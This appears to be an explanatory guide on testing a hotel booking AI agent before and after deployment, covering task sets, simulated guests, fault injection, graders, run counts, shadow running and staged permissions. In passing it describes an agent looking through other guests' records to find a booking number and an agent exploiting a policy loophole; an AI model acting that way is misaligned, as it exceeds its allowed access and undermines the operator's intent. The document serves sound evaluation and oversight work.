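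Before using a task, the tester should ask two people who know the job to judge some sample attempts separately. If they disagree on which ones pass, the task or the policy is unclear. Someone should also complete the task by hand, then confirm that the result passes every check and that an agent that does nothing fails.

The set also needs requests that the agent should refuse. If every task ends in a changed booking, an agent that agrees to everything will score well. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its chat product and had to test both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't. An agent that does nothing in a refusal task would leave the bookings correct, so the checks should also require it to explain the refusal to the guest.

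Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. That is enough to find obvious faults and check whether fixes worked, but far too few to show that harmful changes are rare.

### Adding simulated guests and longer requests

A second model can play the user, as in ThinkingBox-Bench. In a hotel test, the model playing the guest might get a list of facts to reveal only when asked, such as the booking number and preferred dates, and be told not to invent anything.

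Simulated users sometimes break these rules, and a tester can't read every message. In the audit of ThinkingBox-Bench's simulated user, people confirmed only about half of the sampled messages that the two models had flagged, but all 60 of those that the models had cleared. So it seems reasonable to have models screen the messages and people read only the flagged ones. In that audit, people would have had 1,227 messages to read instead of 19,390. (A clean sample of 60 still leaves room for an error rate of up to about 5% among the cleared messages.)

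Simulated customers tend to be more patient and cooperative than real ones, so some of the hotel's simulated guests should give a wrong booking number, object to the fee or change their minds. The company can base these behaviors on past conversations. Even so, simulated guests can't show how real guests will react to the agent.

The requests should also vary in length, as the tasks in HORIZON do. For example, the agent could have to:

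1. Move one booking.
2. Move one booking that needs a manager's approval.
3. Move four linked family bookings that share a voucher.
4. Move a ten-room group, with two names changing partway through.

The tester can then see where success starts to fall. If the agent handles 95% of single bookings correctly but only 60% of group bookings, the company could use it for single bookings and leave groups to staff. The company shouldn't assume that an agent that can handle ten rooms can handle thirty.

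Every task should run several times, since one success doesn't show that the agent can repeat it. Five attempts are enough to tell many consistent failures from occasional ones. An agent that fails all five may have misread the policy.

The task itself may also be broken. Anthropic considers this the most likely explanation when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts. But most of the ThinkingBox-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed were possible, since Kimi-K3 sometimes passed them. Trying a second model is an easy way to check whether a task is possible.

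### Injecting faults

Real systems don't always answer requests promptly and correctly. To reproduce this in a clean copy, the tester can put a small program between the agent and its tools that sometimes delays a reply, cuts it short, renames a field or returns an error.

For the booking agent, the worst moment for a fault is just after a payment. If the payment service takes the $85 but its reply never arrives, an agent that tries again will charge the guest twice. A careful agent would first check whether the charge went through. The test's check for a single $85 charge would distinguish these two agents, but only if the tester makes the fault happen at that moment.

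*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents under random faults. In the runs with faults, about 17.5% of tool calls went wrong. The benchmark has 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final records. Gupta ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two harnesses, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also has it reflect on its failures.

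Gupta also reworded the requests, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) on the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) on the most heavily altered version. GPT-4o had a similar drop. This is the benchmark's clearest result, and it suggests that the hotel company should write each request in several ways.

The comparison between types of fault is much weaker. There were 80 runs for each type.

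| Fault | Failed runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 1 | 98.75% |
| Partial replies only | 2 | 97.5% |
| A mixture | 3 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only (the service refuses requests that come too fast) | 5 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits cause the most failures, but a difference of two to four failed runs could easily be chance. So could the difference in recovery between ReAct, which recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and Reflexion, which recovered from 35 of 52. ReliabilityBench used two old models and only 20 tasks, with two runs of each task, so it is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence about today's agents. Gupta also advises expecting 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but this is a guess because the paper has no production data.

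The tasks were short as well. Gupta's runs used about 2,500 tokens each, while Opus 5 used roughly 500,000 on an average booking task in ThinkingBox-Bench. A fault rate that suits short tasks may be too high for long ones. If 17.5% of calls fail, a task with five calls has about one fault, but a task with 100 calls has 17 or 18, far more than in most working systems. For long tasks, the hotel company should use the fault rate in its own logs, then add separate runs with one fault at a chosen moment. These tests cover only the faults their designers thought to include.

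### Choosing a grader

The checks on the final records can all run as code, but the agent's messages to guests need a different kind of grader.

| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses | Use for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast, cheap, and gives the same verdict every time | Rejects valid results that its author didn't foresee | Bookings, payments, approvals |
| Model | Can judge free text and varied solutions | Can be wrong or inconsistent, and costs more | Whether the agent explained the fee clearly |
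| Human | Closest to what the company actually wants | Slow and expensive, and people disagree | Checking the other two, and disputed cases |

Model graders agree with each other more when experts write the criteria. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had three models grade 92 attempts to turn a visual design into a working web page. The graders' average agreement on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 with criteria written by experienced engineers and 0.46 with criteria written by a language model.

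The experts' criteria described events that a grader could see in the record, such as the agent inspecting the design before it started coding. For the booking agent, "stated the $25 fee before asking the guest to agree" is a better criterion than "was transparent about costs". Agreement among the three grading models doesn't prove that they are right, because they can all make the same mistake. The company still needs to compare a sample of their verdicts with its staff's.

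Anthropic recommends using a separate model grader for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide. Using a different model for the grader than for the agent being tested also makes sense. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a grader that shares the agent's model may misread a policy in the same way the agent does.

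Anthropic also recommends partial credit, since an agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see progress. When deciding whether to deploy, though, the hotel company should count only attempts that pass every check, so a booking with the right dates but a double charge counts as a failure.

### Reading the trajectories

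Even careful graders make mistakes that can't be seen from the score alone. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. We don't know how much of the gain came from each change, but the first score was a poor measure of the model's ability.

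For the booking agent, somebody should read every attempt that ended in a harmful change, along with a random sample of the other failures. They should also read some of the successes, because an agent can reach the right result in a way the company wouldn't accept. For example, it might look through other guests' records to find the booking number instead of asking for it.

Sometimes the agent's solution is better than the expected one. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader marked it as a failure. Before guests start asking for similar workarounds, a hotel should decide whether it is happy for its agent to find them or considers them a loss of revenue.

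Reading through an agent's attempts is a good way to learn why it fails, but reading all of them takes too long, so this is a poor way to measure its failure rate.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the booking agent completes *n* test requests with no harmful changes. If its true rate of harmful changes were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

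*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so 299 runs

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate. If the tester sees a failure, the number of runs needed goes up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The tester should choose the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before starting. Adding runs after each failure until the result looks good enough would give a weak agent extra chances to pass.

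An agent needs to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate of harmful changes is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without one. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about a quarter of the time. A company that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the limit should plan for a larger test that allows a few failures.

The 1% limit may also be too high. With 10,000 requests a month, it would allow 100 guests to get a wrong booking or charge. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often staff make the same mistakes, which many companies will have to measure for the first time.

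### Why 300 runs of one task aren't enough

The calculation assumes that each run is an independent sample of the job. Running one request 300 times shows how reliably the agent handles that request, but provides almost no information about how it handles others.

Suppose the agent mishandles every booking paid for with a gift voucher and handles all other requests correctly. If these bookings make up 2% of requests, its true failure rate is twice the 1% limit. The tester can afford 300 runs and picks requests at random.

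| How the tester uses 300 runs | Chance of missing the voucher problem |
|---|---|
| 1 request, 300 times | 98% |
| 30 requests, 10 times each | 55% |
| 100 requests, 3 times each | 13% |
| 300 requests, once each | 0.2% |

Li and colleagues give a formula that shows the same thing for average scores. Each task *x* has its own success rate θ, and the agent attempts it *N* times:

variance of the average = (variance of θ between tasks + average of θ(1 − θ)/*N*) ÷ number of tasks

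More attempts per task shrink only the second term in the brackets. More tasks shrink the whole expression.

The effect is large in practice. Opus 5 attempted each of the 104 booking tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench 20 times and succeeded on 50% of the 2,080 attempts. If all the attempts had been independent, the standard error would have been 1.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues report 4.4 points, the standard error expected from about 130 independent attempts.

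The hotel company therefore needs about 300 different requests, drawn at random from a recent month and rebuilt with invented guests. If staff choose "typical" requests instead, they may leave out the odd ones that cause trouble. The first attempt at each request gives the estimate for the whole job, and repeat attempts show which failures are occasional. The result holds only for requests like that month's, so a test in March won't include the problems of the Christmas season.

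### What the test costs

Running the agent is often the cheaper part of testing. At about 500,000 tokens per attempt, running 300 requests five times each would use roughly 750 million tokens. Most of these are earlier conversation that the harness resends every turn, and providers usually charge less for them. At an assumed average of $2 per million tokens, the bill would be about $1,500. A model that takes fewer turns can cost much less. GPT-5.4 used about 200,000 tokens per attempt on the same kind of task.

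Writing the tasks costs more. If a person needs two hours to rebuild a request, write its checks and confirm that they work, 300 requests take 600 hours, or $30,000 at $50 an hour. The company could save time by producing variations from a few templates. But ten variations on a date change may all miss the voucher problem, so they are less useful than ten separate requests.

Testing to a rate of 0.1% would take ten times as many requests, which few companies would pay for. It makes more sense to block the worst actions in software, test the rest to about 1%, and use checked work from the later stages to lower the estimate.

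### Running alongside staff

In the next stage, the agent and staff receive the same real requests, but the agent's changes go only to the copy. Staff handle every request as usual, and the company compares the results. Where they differ, a reviewer who doesn't know which result is the agent's should decide which is correct, because staff make mistakes too. These reviews also give the company the staff error rate it needs for comparison.

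Shadow running exposes the agent to the odd requests and messy records that the test tasks left out. But it has a serious weakness for long tasks, because the guest is answering the staff member rather than the agent. If the agent would have asked a different question or offered different dates, the rest of the real conversation no longer fits the agent's choices. The comparison works well for short requests and for the agent's first few decisions, but it becomes less informative as the task goes on and can't show how guests would respond to the agent.

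### Widening permissions in stages

Hsu and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, which a company could use as stages. At the lowest level, the agent can only read and suggest. At the middle level, it carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every important action. Above that, it handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. At the highest level, it acts without approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits.

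They also sort actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard each is to undo. Reading a record changes nothing, while moving money is irreversible. The booking agent could therefore be allowed to change dates long before it is allowed to issue refunds.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the stage can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Prepare any change, which a person must approve | How the agent would do without a reviewer |
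| Simple changes alone | Change dates when there is no charge or refund | How it handles payments unsupervised |
| Charges alone | Also charge fees the guest has accepted | How it handles refunds and group bookings |
| Full job | Also issue refunds up to $500 and change groups of up to ten rooms | How it will handle new policies and new kinds of request |

The approval stage works only if people read what they approve. Reviewers who see hundreds of correct proposals tend to start approving them without reading. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent is effectively operating without approval.

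They also suggest planting wrong proposals and blocking them from taking effect. Suppose the hotel plants 20 and staff catch 12, missing 40%. If the agent's own errors are about as easy to spot, an agent that makes harmful proposals on 2% of requests would still cause harm on about 0.8% of them.

The company can use the same arithmetic to decide when to let the agent do more on its own. For example, before letting it change dates alone, the company could require that a person check 300 date changes in a row and find none that needed correction. With 10,000 requests a month, there would be enough cases to check, but checking them takes time. Counting complaints instead would take less time but be much less reliable, because some guests won't notice a mistake until they arrive.

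Checking should continue after the agent starts working alone. Most failed attempts look finished, so staff need to compare a random sample of completed requests with the records. They should also count how many requests the agent handled, because three wrong bookings in a week call for a very different response if there were 200 requests than if there were 2,000.

### Retesting after a change

This evidence covers one version of the agent. A new model, an edited instruction, an extra tool or a software update at the payment company can change how the agent behaves. Pan and colleagues advise recording each change and retesting whatever it affects. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, the claim expires after a month or after any important change, whichever comes first.

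A full retest every month would be expensive. Anthropic keeps a set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass, so a drop in the score shows that something has broken. The hotel company could run a set like this after each small change, and run the full set of 300 requests only when the agent gets a new model or a new permission. When the agent makes a mistake with a real guest, staff can add that request to the smaller set. They should keep it out of the random sample, because a sample full of past failures would no longer represent the job.
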